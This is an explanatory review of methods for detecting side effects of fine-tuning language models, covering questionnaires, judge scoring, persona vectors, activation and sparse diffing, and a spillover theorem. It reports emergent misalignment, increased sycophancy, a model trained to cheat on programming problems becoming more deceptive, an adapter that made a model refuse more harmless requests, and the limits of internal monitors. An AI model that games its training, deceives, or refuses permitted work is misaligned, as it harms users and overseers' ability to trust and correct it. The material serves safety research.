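Shifts in token rank are easier to interpret than a divergence. After "I feel", the healthy model's three most probable words were "grateful" (0.40), "excited" (0.09) and "good" (0.02), while the depressive model's were "tired" (0.08), "sad" (0.05) and "nothing" (0.04). These words show that the change was towards gloom, which a divergence would not. However, ranks don't reflect the size of the probabilities. "Grateful" and "tired" each ranked first in its model, but the depressive model gave 83% of its probability to words outside its top three, compared with 49% for the healthy model.

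JSD, like KL divergence, does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Suppose a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 90% of the time and "the" (as in "the city of Paris") 10% of the time, and fine-tuning swaps the two probabilities. The JSD is 0.37, more than any in the table, but the user learns the same fact. Yet fine-tuning can raise the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 2.83%, the rate that Drake and Eberstadt found, with a JSD of only 0.008 over the whole answer.

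Tests of a single next token also cannot detect harm that begins thirty words into an answer. Sampling whole answers and adding up the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models at each token covers these later words too. These measures may be most useful for sorting prompts, so that a person can read the answers where the two models differ most.

### Trait questionnaires and judged answers

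Researchers check whether a model has become gloomier or ruder by giving it a personality questionnaire or by asking a judge, usually another language model, to score its open-ended answers. Questionnaires need few resources, and they give the same result each time if the researcher takes the answers from the model's probabilities. Milano and Marocco took the probabilities of the permitted options, such as the digits 1 to 4, rescaled them to add up to one, and summed those for the severe options. On a standard depression questionnaire, this sum was 0.88 for the depressive Qwen model and 0.13 for the healthy one.

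Rescaling produces a score even when the model might not have answered. If the four digits together have a probability of 2% and the other 98% goes to the start of a refusal, the questionnaire score reflects only the 2%. The questionnaire was also much closer to the training than the sentence openings were, because in both the training and the questionnaire the models had to pick a numbered option.

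The questionnaires could distinguish one trait from another. The depressive model scored only 0.26 for paranoia, while a control model trained to make negative choices of no particular kind scored 0.66 for paranoia and 0.82 for depression. General negativity would therefore have produced a different profile.

Models can also respond to the layout of a questionnaire instead of its content. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023), the smallest GPT-2 model rated every statement about itself "very accurate" when the options appeared in their original order and "very inaccurate" when the order was reversed. Newer models are also biased. The project site *Personality in weight space* reports that Qwen3.5-4B, before any trait training, gave an average rating of 4.64 out of 5 to statements that indicate a trait and 2.88 to statements that indicate the opposite. A consistent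 respondent would have disagreed more strongly with the second group. If fine-tuning made such a model slightly more likely to agree with any statement, the questionnaire could register this as a change in personality.

A judge avoids these problems because it scores what users would read. The two methods can also disagree because a model may describe itself in one way and behave in another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a related example with system prompts. A simulated user disputed a model's correct answers to 500 general-knowledge questions. The model normally gave way 22.6% of the time. A prompt that described the behaviour ("You yield to social pressure", followed by an explanation) raised the rate to 38.6%. A prompt that told the model it was "extremely sycophantic" and always agreed with the user raised it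 by only 0.8 percentage points. Accepting a label and showing the behaviour were almost unrelated here, which is a reason to doubt that a model's self-description would reveal such a side effect.

Training can also make questionnaire results unreliable. A model that has learned to be verbose may no longer reply with a single letter, and one that has learned to be anxious might give answers that don't show it. It seems sensible to use questionnaires for screening, with the options in several orders and some statements reversed, and to base conclusions on free-form answers scored by judges. Judges also make mistakes, so people need to check a sample of their scores.

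### Trait spillover and a control that was not neutral

Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues used both methods in *Persona Cartography* (2026). They trained LoRA adapters to raise or lower each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The study covers six models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights, and the most detailed tests used Llama 3.1 8B. According to a judge calibrated against human ratings, all ten adapters for that model changed their own trait more than the other four. Most adapters also moved other traits. In *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), an anonymous replication on another model, only seven or eight of the ten adapters, depending on the version, moved their intended trait the most.

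The side effects extended to safety. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests, even though the training description of agreeableness included compliance. The description also included altruism, and the adapter lowered both, so reduced altruism may explain the result. Raising agreeableness made the model resist more jailbreaks but also refuse more harmless requests. A personality test would not have predicted these effects with any confidence, so measuring them required separate safety tests.

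Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter by the same process, but with a written character description that specified no variation on any of the five traits. They then counted how often Llama apologised when a user disputed a correct answer. The control adapter changed the rate of these apologies almost as much as the adapter that raised agreeableness.

The control suggests that most of the effect on apologies came from the training process rather than from agreeableness, which would otherwise have been the natural explanation. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was telling the model not to vary or some other part of the process. The control adapter was itself a fine-tuned model with side effects, so it could not replace the original model as a baseline. A developer should report both the change from the reference model, which is what users will notice, and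 the change from the control, which shows how much the target data contributed.

### The cross-effect matrix

Most studies test a few side effects that the researchers thought of in advance. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, such as empathy, use of analogies and strictness of refusal, and measured how changing each one affected all the others. They used activation steering, the method that Vennemeyer and colleagues used to separate praise from agreement. Steering does not change the model's weights, so the results do not describe fine-tuning, but the study's design could be adapted to it.

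Ong and colleagues recorded side effects in a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To fill in a row, they first found the widest range of steering strengths at which the model still wrote normal text. They then sampled four answers to every prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range. The 96 prompts included 16 from each of six contexts, such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

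For each prompt p, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores. If i is the steered behaviour and j the measured one, the slope of the line is

slope(i, j, p) = Σ (α − ᾱ) × s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²,

where α is the steering strength for an answer, ᾱ is the average strength, s is the answer's score for behaviour j, and the sums run over the 20 answers. The matrix entry M(i, j) is the average slope over the 96 prompts. Multiplying it by the width of the strength range gives the total change in score. For example, a slope of 3 over a range from −0.04 to 0.04 amounts to a change of 0.24 points.

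To separate real effects from noise, the researchers computed

t(i, j) = M(i, j) / (σ / √96),

where σ is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts. This treats the prompt, and not the single answer, as the unit of evidence. For Gemma-3-4B, one of the three models, there were 3,432 such tests. If steering had no side effects at all, the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 170 of them. Ong and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05, and accepts every result up to that point. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted results should then be false alarms.

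After the correction, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a side effect, depending on the model, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point.

The effects between two traits often differed by direction. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Therefore, a developer who knows that training for warmth increases sycophancy can't infer what training against sycophancy will do to warmth.

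A single pattern, ranging from terse answers to ones in which the model elaborated, explained and took the initiative, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. The count of side effects is therefore hard to interpret, because one change in how much the model elaborates can be counted as dozens of separate changes. This matters for the compliment example, where the training answers are brisk. However, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern, and answer length explained at most 19% of the effects.

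Several checks support the measurements. Random steering directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points, far below the smallest change the tests could reliably detect (0.10 to 0.12). When Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86. A second judge from another model family ranked answers much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93.

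The check against human judgement was weaker. One of the researchers, who did not see the judge's scores, rated answers for 15 behaviours by correcting a language model's draft ratings. The correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores reached the agreed minimum of 0.70 for only four behaviours, and the lowest was 0.30. Two language models can give very similar scores for "initiative" even if those scores measure something different from what a person means by the word.

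A version for fine-tuning would need a trained model in place of each steering direction. With three random seeds per behaviour, that would take 201 training runs for each objective compared. Saved checkpoints could replace the steering strength, or the developer could multiply a LoRA adapter's weights by a scaling factor, since Baines and colleagues found that the target trait mostly rose or fell steadily with that factor. Control adapters would replace the random directions. The rows would have to show side effects at equal target success, whereas Ong and colleagues report them over the whole usable range of strengths.

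Measuring the full matrix would take a lot of computation. The steering version took about 128,000 answers per model, and scoring each on 67 behaviours produces more than eight million scores. But a developer who wants to change one behaviour needs only one row of the matrix, which takes 1,920 answers per training run.

### Harm that an average hides

Averaging results over everyone the model serves can mislead a developer, even one who tests a thorough list of behaviours. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked language models to answer a survey question as if they were people of a given country, sex, age and education. The models rated how important God is in the person's life, from 1 to 10. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared these ratings with those of real World Values Survey respondents for 63 demographic groups from China, Slovakia and the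 United States.

They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which suits ordered scales. If F(k) is the share of answers at or below k, the distance is

W = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|,

with k running from 1 to 9. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if all the people answer 1 and the model always answers 10. Moving an answer from 10 to 9 changes the distance only a little, and moving it from 10 to 1 changes it nine times as much. KL divergence and JSD ignore the order of the options, so they would treat the two moves alike.

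Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik-11B on the most common survey answers of the five American groups it had matched worst. None of the training questions were about religion, but the mismatch on a question about God fell for all five groups, by 16.8% on average. For the 58 other groups, the mismatch rose by an average of 0.019, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.325 after correction). The results look very different when broken down by country.

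| Groups not used in training | Number | Average change in mismatch | Percentage change | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23 | +0.077 | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |
| Slovakia | 23 | −0.032 | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| United States | 12 | +0.008 | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |

The training had raised the model's answers for everyone. This improved the match for the Slovak groups, since Slovaks rate the importance of God almost as highly as Americans do (6.4 on average, against 6.7). The Chinese average is 2.8, so the same increase made the match for Chinese groups much worse. After fine-tuning, the five worst-matched groups were all older Chinese people.

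The overall average, though not significant, also does not rule out a substantial side effect. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about −0.002 to +0.040, and the five target groups improved by 0.058, so the data are compatible with an average harm about two-thirds as large as the benefit. Failing to detect a side effect is weak evidence that there is none, especially in a small test.

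The study is limited to one survey question, and its confidence intervals for each group reflect only the sampling of human respondents, treating the model's 100 answers as fixed. The harm increased with cultural distance from the training groups (r = 0.57), but the researchers measured that distance by country, so it took only three values. The developer removing compliments should decide in advance which groups to examine, such as children or people in distress, because searching for subgroups afterwards will almost always turn up one that seems to have been harmed.

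### An acceptance rule

With these measurements in hand, the developer still has to decide whether to accept the fine-tuned model. A simple rule sets a minimum change on the target and a maximum change elsewhere. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used one when they trained models to simulate people who fall for misinformation. Their Llama model judged whether short claims were true. They wanted it to believe more false claims with a particular framing, such as an appeal to authority, so they reduced the training penalty for mistakes on those claims. They accepted a training setting only if

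- the average probability of accepting false claims with the target framing rose by at least δ, and
- balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true claims and on false ones, changed by no more than ε.

The developer chooses δ and ε to suit the application. In the setting De Lima and colleagues selected for Llama, acceptance with the target framing rose by up to 0.053 and balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.015. The rule excluded Mistral-7B, which became less likely to accept false claims under the same treatment.

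However, the setting that passed was not very selective. Training on authoritative framing raised the model's probability of accepting false claims with that framing by 0.053, and by 0.047 to 0.056 for each of the other framings, including plain wording. Balanced accuracy did not reveal this, because it can stay the same when a model accepts more false claims and more true ones. It also started at only 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall. A control that spread the same reduction in penalty over random false claims raised acceptance even more, by 0.109 overall.

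Limits based on accuracy are common. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), for instance, searched for steering strengths that lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by no more than 5%. Such a limit would miss a model that has become easier to talk out of its answers. The system prompt that made a model give way 16 points more often left its accuracy before any challenge almost unchanged, at 56.6% compared with 56.3%.

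A better rule sets a separate limit for each behaviour and group that the developer wants to protect, and takes uncertainty into account. The developer accepts the model only if

- the lower end of the confidence interval for the target change is at least δ, and
- for every protected behaviour or group k, the upper end of the confidence interval for the harm is at most εₖ.

Under this rule, a small or noisy test makes the model less likely to pass, whereas a developer can benefit from testing less if the rule fails a model only when tests find significant harm. Adding protected behaviours can only make this rule stricter, since the model has to pass every test.

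For the compliment, δ might be a fall of 50 percentage points in the share of answers that open with one. The developer might allow wrongful apologies to rise by two points and refusals of dangerous requests to fall by one, and set separate limits for conversations with people in distress. Limits this small require large tests. If the reference model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, each model needs to answer about 1,700 of them for a fine-tuned model that still refuses 99% to have a 90% chance of passing the one-point limit.

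## What do a model's internal activations reveal about side effects?

Testing a model's answers reveals only the side effects that the test prompts trigger. A developer who has the model's weights can also look for changes in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a token. Later layers use these numbers to predict the next token, so the numbers carry information about the topic, the tone and the character the model is playing. In Qwen2.5-14B, each of the 48 layers outputs 5,120 numbers per token, which one can treat as a point in 5,120-dimensional space.

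### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in this space that corresponds to a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To build a vector for sycophancy, a researcher writes some system prompts that ask for sycophancy and others that ask for the opposite. The model answers the same questions under both, and a judge model discards answers that don't follow their instructions. If h(x) is the average activation at a chosen layer over the tokens of answer x, the persona vector is

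v = (average of h(x) over answers that show the trait) − (average of h(x) over answers that do not).

Both groups answer the same questions, so most of what the activations encode about the subject matter cancels out.

To measure the effect of fine-tuning, the developer runs the reference model and the fine-tuned model over the same text and subtracts one average activation from the other. This gives the drift Δ, which the developer projects onto the vector:

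shift = Δ · v / |v|.

A positive shift means that the activations moved towards the trait. Dividing the shift by the length of Δ gives the cosine, which is 1 if all of the drift is towards the trait and 0 if none of it is. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a rank-1 LoRA, its activations moved 15.1 units along a misalignment direction. The total drift was 88 units, so the cosine was 0.17. Training all the weights on the same data moved the activations 16.1 units the opposite way, with a total drift of 154 units and a cosine of −0.10. In both cases, nearly all of the drift was in directions that the shift doesn't measure.

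A developer can also project a training set onto the sycophancy vector before training. The reference model processes each example answer and its own answer to the same prompt. If the examples lie further along the vector on average than its own answers, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. In the compliment example, the developer could project the copywriter's answers onto an empathy vector and would get an early warning if they were much colder than the chatbot's own.

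Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), and can identify the training data responsible, according to *Concept Influence* (2026). *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), by Nghiem and colleagues, tested the "evil" vector independently. They rebuilt it from the released prompts, using 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers per model before filtering, and tried to tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning on held-out datasets. With two of the classifiers they tried, the vector gave false alarms in 8.4% of harmless cases and missed 14.7% or 16.6% of harmful ones, depending on the classifier.

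Those error rates are respectable, but most flagged runs could still be harmless if harmful side effects are rare. If one fine-tuning run in 50 were harmful and the same rates applied to whole runs, the monitor would flag about 99 of every 1,000 runs, and only 17 of those would be harmful. A monitor that combined seven traits did better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that this monitor separated harmful from harmless training almost perfectly on three kinds of data not used to build it.

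### Choosing the direction and the text

Different methods of building a vector for the same trait can produce different directions. Drake and Eberstadt built one misalignment direction from the answers of models trained on insecure code, and a second by applying Chen and colleagues' procedure to the original model. The cosine between the two was 0.35 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.07 to 0.17 after correcting for directions in which the model's activations vary a lot anyway. Yet adding either vector to the activations of the pretrained base model made it give more misaligned answers.

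Misalignment directions also differ between training sets. After the same correction, the directions from insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.27, and the other pairs among code, medicine, finance and sport had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeating the code training with new random seeds gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so chance variation between runs does not explain the difference. A monitor built from one case of emergent misalignment might therefore miss another. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, but removing the vector built by the standard procedure did not reduce them.

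Even the sign of a shift can depend on the text the models process. The LoRA models trained on insecure code appeared to move towards misalignment on the answers used to build the direction, but slightly away from it on 200 ordinary answers from the original model, with cosines between −0.03 and −0.08. Models trained on insecure code still scored higher than models trained on secure code on both sets of answers. A comparison with a control run is therefore more trustworthy than the raw shift, as it is for tests of answers.

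For some traits, the standard procedure doesn't produce a usable vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) audited 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A trait was "natural" if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and adding the vector raised the score by no more than 10 points. A "steerable" trait started below 70 and rose by at least 10. A trait was "intractable" if its score started low and hardly changed, or if there were no suitable answers to build a vector from. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable.

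Sycophancy was steerable in both models, which helps developers who want to monitor flattery. A vector for "evil" was harder to obtain because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil answers needed to calculate it. Zeng and colleagues instead built the vector in a publicly available version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding this vector to the original model raised its evil score to as much as 61.6. Developers may need a similar workaround for the traits they worry about most, since safety training teaches models to refuse to display them.

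The audit did not compare the vectors with random directions of the same length, so some of the effects may not be specific to the traits. It also left open whether the vectors still work after fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that they do, since vectors taken from early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished chat model, after far more training than a typical fine-tuning run involves.

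### The Assistant Axis

Persona vectors require the developer to name the traits in advance. Lu and colleagues instead looked for the main way a model's possible characters differ. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers where the model had not taken on the role. They averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis to the averages, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

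The first direction was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters at one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end, but it was far from the extremes of the other main directions. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles that the models had fully played. This axis is in effect a persona vector for the assistant.

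Steering experiments support this interpretation. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant's end, the models more readily took on the identity of their assigned role. Qwen normally named its developer when asked where it came from while playing an economist, but under steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing activations towards the assistant's end made the models give fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that ask for a harmful persona.

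A developer could check whether fine-tuning has moved a model away from its default persona by comparing its position along the axis with the reference model's. Both models need to be given the same conversations, because the latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position. Lu and colleagues studied drift within conversations and left tracking it during training to future work. But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that training on harmful advice weakened internal features linked to the assistant's identity, refusals and empathetic language, and strengthened features linked to role-play and sarcasm. Such a model would probably sit further from the assistant's end of the axis.

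Distance from the default is only a rough guide to harm. In the study by Lu and colleagues, a model's position while playing a role correlated with how often it then answered a harmful request (r = 0.39 to 0.52), which leaves at least 73% of the variation unexplained. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. In the compliment example, the axis could also miss a chatbot becoming curt with unhappy users, because a curt chatbot might stay near the assistant's end, where the reviewer and evaluator roles are.

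Drake and Eberstadt found a similar problem with a related direction, the difference between a chat model and its pretrained base. Every chat model they trained on code moved strongly back towards the base (cosines of −0.75 to −0.80), whether the code was secure or insecure. Only the LoRA models trained on insecure code became noticeably misaligned.

### Traces of the training topic

Activations can also reveal what a model was trained on, even while it processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. For each of the five positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the samples.

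To interpret the average difference, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word and looked at which words came out. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. For example, training on number sequences had given one Qwen model a preference for cats. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist with the difference added, the model produced one about "cozy cat coffee".

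The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned bad advice, six played a word-guessing game and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 received the activation results and could send five prompts to the models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for a second agent that could send 50 prompts but didn't have those results. The first agent described the training in detail for 30% of the models, and the second did so for 1%.

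This is most useful to someone auditing another company's model, since developers already know the topic of their own training data. For the developer, the trace is itself a small side effect, because it partly primes the model to produce text about cats or cake when nothing in the input calls for it.

Minder and colleagues interpret the traces as overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a model can lower its training loss by representing cake all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This worsened predictions of the training data in all three models they tested. It improved predictions of unrelated text in the Qwen and Llama models, as one would expect if the traces were overfitting. In the Gemma model, it made those predictions slightly worse,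 about as much as replacing activations along an arbitrary direction did.

Mixing pretraining text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding one sample of ordinary text for every ten training examples made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify anything more specific than the broad topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, which may explain some of the improvement. Measuring how much would require comparing models that learned the facts equally well.

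A model that shows no trace may still have side effects. Broad chat training left few traces or none, even though it changes a model's behaviour far more than training on a set of documents about cake does. The method finds what the training examples have in common, so it would probably miss side effects of more varied data.

### Sparse model diffing

A single activation difference mixes many concepts. Sparse methods separate them by training a second network to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to have one recognisable meaning, such as chemistry or sarcasm. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) used such features in *Reviving Your MNEME* to predict the side effects of fine-tuning and of unlearning (training a model to lose specific knowledge).

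They first ran the original and the changed model over about 200 million tokens of general text and trained one dictionary of roughly 100,000 features for both. Each feature has its own direction dⱼ in each model. To see how much a model uses feature j, one rebuilds its activations without that feature and finds the coefficient β that best fills the gap:

βⱼ = the value of β that minimises |h − ĥ₋ⱼ − β dⱼ|², summed over the text,

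where h is the true activation and ĥ₋ⱼ the rebuilt one. A larger coefficient in the changed model means that training amplified the feature, and a smaller one that training suppressed it. A language model then described each feature from the passages that activated it most, and the researchers matched these descriptions to school subjects or harmful behaviours. All of this happens after fine-tuning, so the method predicts which tests the new model will do badly on, not what a dataset will do.

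The table shows the percentage of actual side effects found by the method, by GPT-4o guessing from the training topic, and by random guessing.

| Model and training | Sparse diffing | GPT-4o's guess | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, unlearning of hazardous knowledge | 96 | 47 | 47 |
| Llama 8B, unlearning of hazardous knowledge | 92 | 45 | 47 |
| Qwen 7B, insecure code | 68.2 | 27.9 | 49.7 |
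| Llama 2 7B, ten examples of total obedience | 82.2 | 37.1 | 48.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary instruction-following data | 92.9 | 94.1 | 49.9 |

Kassem and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but by their definition they are recall. A method that predicted every possible side effect would score 100%, so precision, the share of predictions that were correct, is just as important. In the obedience test, sparse diffing had 100% precision, but the published scores imply that random guessing had about 99%. Nearly every candidate on the list must therefore have been a real side effect, which left almost no opportunity for a method to make a false prediction.

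False alarms are a serious concern because fine-tuning changes so many features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that 7% to 27% of features shifted after harmful or harmless training. Most of these had no apparent connection with alignment, and a small fraction accounted for most of the total shift. For ordinary instruction-following data, where a developer would most like help, GPT-4o guessed slightly better than the diffing did, without access to the model. Kassem and colleagues also caution that their results are correlational, so a suppressed chemistry feature is a good reason to run a chemistry test but does not prove that the model has become worse at chemistry.

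### When activations and answers disagree

A model's activations sometimes shift without any visible change in its behaviour. In one of five runs by Drake and Eberstadt, the activations of the chat model trained on insecure code moved 6.6 units towards misalignment, compared with 2.0 for its secure-code control. Yet each model gave only one misaligned answer in 800.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides evidence that such a shift can be an early warning rather than a false alarm. A "toxic persona" feature became much more active in GPT-4o when only 5% of the training examples contained malicious code or bad health advice. The rate of misaligned answers was still zero at 5%, and rose only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that was trained to cheat on programming problems and scored 0%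 on the main misalignment test. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive, so the feature's higher activity reflected a real side effect that the main test missed.

Internal monitoring doesn't always give advance warning. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a seven-trait monitor detected significant drift at about the point in training when the model's answers became measurably misaligned.

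Internal measures can wrongly predict which dataset will cause more misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calculated how the first training step would change the probability of prewritten misaligned answers relative to aligned ones in Qwen2.5-14B. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, insecure code pushed the model further towards the misaligned answers than the same code requested for teaching did. But after 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. A first step on harmless chat data also pushed towards the misaligned answers slightly more directly than insecure code did. The measure distinguished two nearly identical datasets that differed in intent, but it would have been a poor way to rank unrelated datasets by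 risk.

Side effects that nobody has thought of are even harder to detect, because a developer has no trait to build a vector for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* tested a partial solution by ranking features by how much their activity changed on the training data, without using any misalignment questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still among the top 100. But to find out which of the 100 affected behaviour, the researchers had to amplify features and score the resulting answers with a test for the misalignment they already knew about.

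## Why does training on a few examples change unrelated answers?

A language model computes every answer with the same weights, so an update that changes its answer to one prompt can change its answers to others. There are two main explanations of why these changes can be large. One is geometrical and applies to any model trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The other is about the model's character. A few internal features influence how a model behaves on many subjects, and narrow training can shift them.

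### An example with two inputs

A simple example is a model with only two weights. Each input has two features, and the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get its output. The target input has features (1, 0), and an unrelated input has features (0.6, 0.8). The developer wants to raise the output for the target input by 1.

The smallest update that achieves this, (1, 0), raises the first weight by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. It also raises the unrelated output by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The update (1, −0.75) is perfectly selective, because it raises the target output by the same amount and changes the unrelated output by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Its length is √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, which is 25% longer than the smallest update.

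Gradient descent won't find the selective update if it trains only on the target input. With a squared loss, every step is a multiple of that input's features, (1, 0), so the second weight never changes. Gradient descent can reach (1, −0.75) only if the objective includes the unrelated input, for instance as a second training example whose output should stay the same. The steps then combine multiples of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which can add up to (1, −0.75).

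Penalising large updates does not help. Suppose a penalty stops the first weight halfway, at 0.5. The target output then rises by 0.5 and the unrelated output by 0.3, so the side effect is still 60% of the intended change. If the developer trains harder until the target output has risen by 1, the unrelated output will again have risen by 0.6.

The selective update, (1, −0.75), can also cause side effects. It lowers the output for an input with features (0, 1) by 0.75, while the smallest update leaves that output unchanged. With only two weights, no update can raise the target output and leave both other outputs unchanged. A language model has billions of weights, so many more selective updates are possible, but the objective still has to specify which outputs to preserve.

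### The spillover theorem

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, proved a similar result for non-linear models, with gradients in place of features. The gradient of an output lists how fast that output changes as each weight changes.

The *fine-tuning tangent space* is the set of all weight changes formed by adding multiples of the fine-tuning examples' gradients, computed at the original weights. In the two-weight example, it is the line through the origin and (1, 0).

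The *tangent-space overlap*, γ, measures how strongly movement within this space affects the inputs whose outputs should not change. To find it, one takes each direction v of length 1 in the tangent space, calculates the average squared change in the unrelated outputs per unit of movement, and keeps the smallest result:

γ² = min over v of E[ |J(x) v|² ],

where J(x) contains the gradients of the outputs for an unrelated input x, and E is the average over such inputs. The two-weight example has only one direction to consider, and γ is 0.6.

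Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in the unrelated outputs. If the outputs keep their ordinary scale, the theorem states that

spillover ≥ c × (γ × |r| / σ)²,

where r lists how far each training output has to move, σ is the fastest rate at which the training outputs can change per unit of weight movement, and c is a positive constant. In the two-weight example, |r| and σ are both 1 and the spillover is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, so the bound holds with c = ½.

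The proof has four steps.

1. The weights have to move. Near the original weights, one unit of movement changes the training outputs by at most 2σ, so fitting the examples requires a movement of at least |r| / 2σ. A known result about gradient descent also gives an upper limit, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
2. Nearly all of this movement lies in the tangent space. Each step combines the gradients at the current weights, and these gradients have hardly changed because the weights have hardly moved. The movement outside the space is at most proportional to |r|², so it becomes negligible when the required change is small.
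3. By the definition of γ, movement inside the space changes the unrelated outputs by at least γ per unit, as a root mean square.
4. These calculations treat the model as if its outputs changed in straight lines. The average squared error from doing so is at most proportional to the fourth power of the movement, so for small movements it cannot cancel the change found in step 3.

The proof shows why small weight changes do not prevent spillover. The update stays in the tangent space because the weights stay close to their original values. There may be an update that leaves the unrelated outputs unchanged, such as (1, −0.75), but gradient descent on the target examples does not move the update out of the tangent space to reach it.

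### Tests of the theorem and its limits

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem on small models with artificial data. They trained each model on two populations of inputs, A and B, then changed the correct outputs for a few examples from A and fine-tuned the model on those. Each population lay near its own six-dimensional subspace, and they varied how many of the six directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average spillover onto B in a linear model rose from 0.0026 when the subspaces shared no directions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In a small network with one attention layer, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493.

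In another test, B had the same average as A but a wider spread, which put its inputs further from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover grew with this distance, so being far from the training data did not protect an input. Some of this growth was inevitable, because the distant inputs were also larger, and a given change to a linear model's weights changes its output in proportion to the size of the input. Adding a penalty on movement away from the original weights made them move much less, but spillover remained large wherever the overlap was large.

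The theorem assumes a squared loss, whereas language models usually train on the probabilities of tokens. It also assumes few examples and small updates. Because γ depends on the least affected direction in the tangent space, adding an example can never raise it. The guarantee therefore weakens as the dataset grows, even if the actual spillover does not.

The theorem needs far more weights than training outputs. This is a serious restriction for language models, which have a separate output for every token in the vocabulary at each position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 6,000 answers of 100 tokens each would give 60 billion training outputs, too many for a model with 14 billion weights. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the datasets used to study emergent misalignment, and Awasthi and colleagues offer it only as a plausible explanation of those results.

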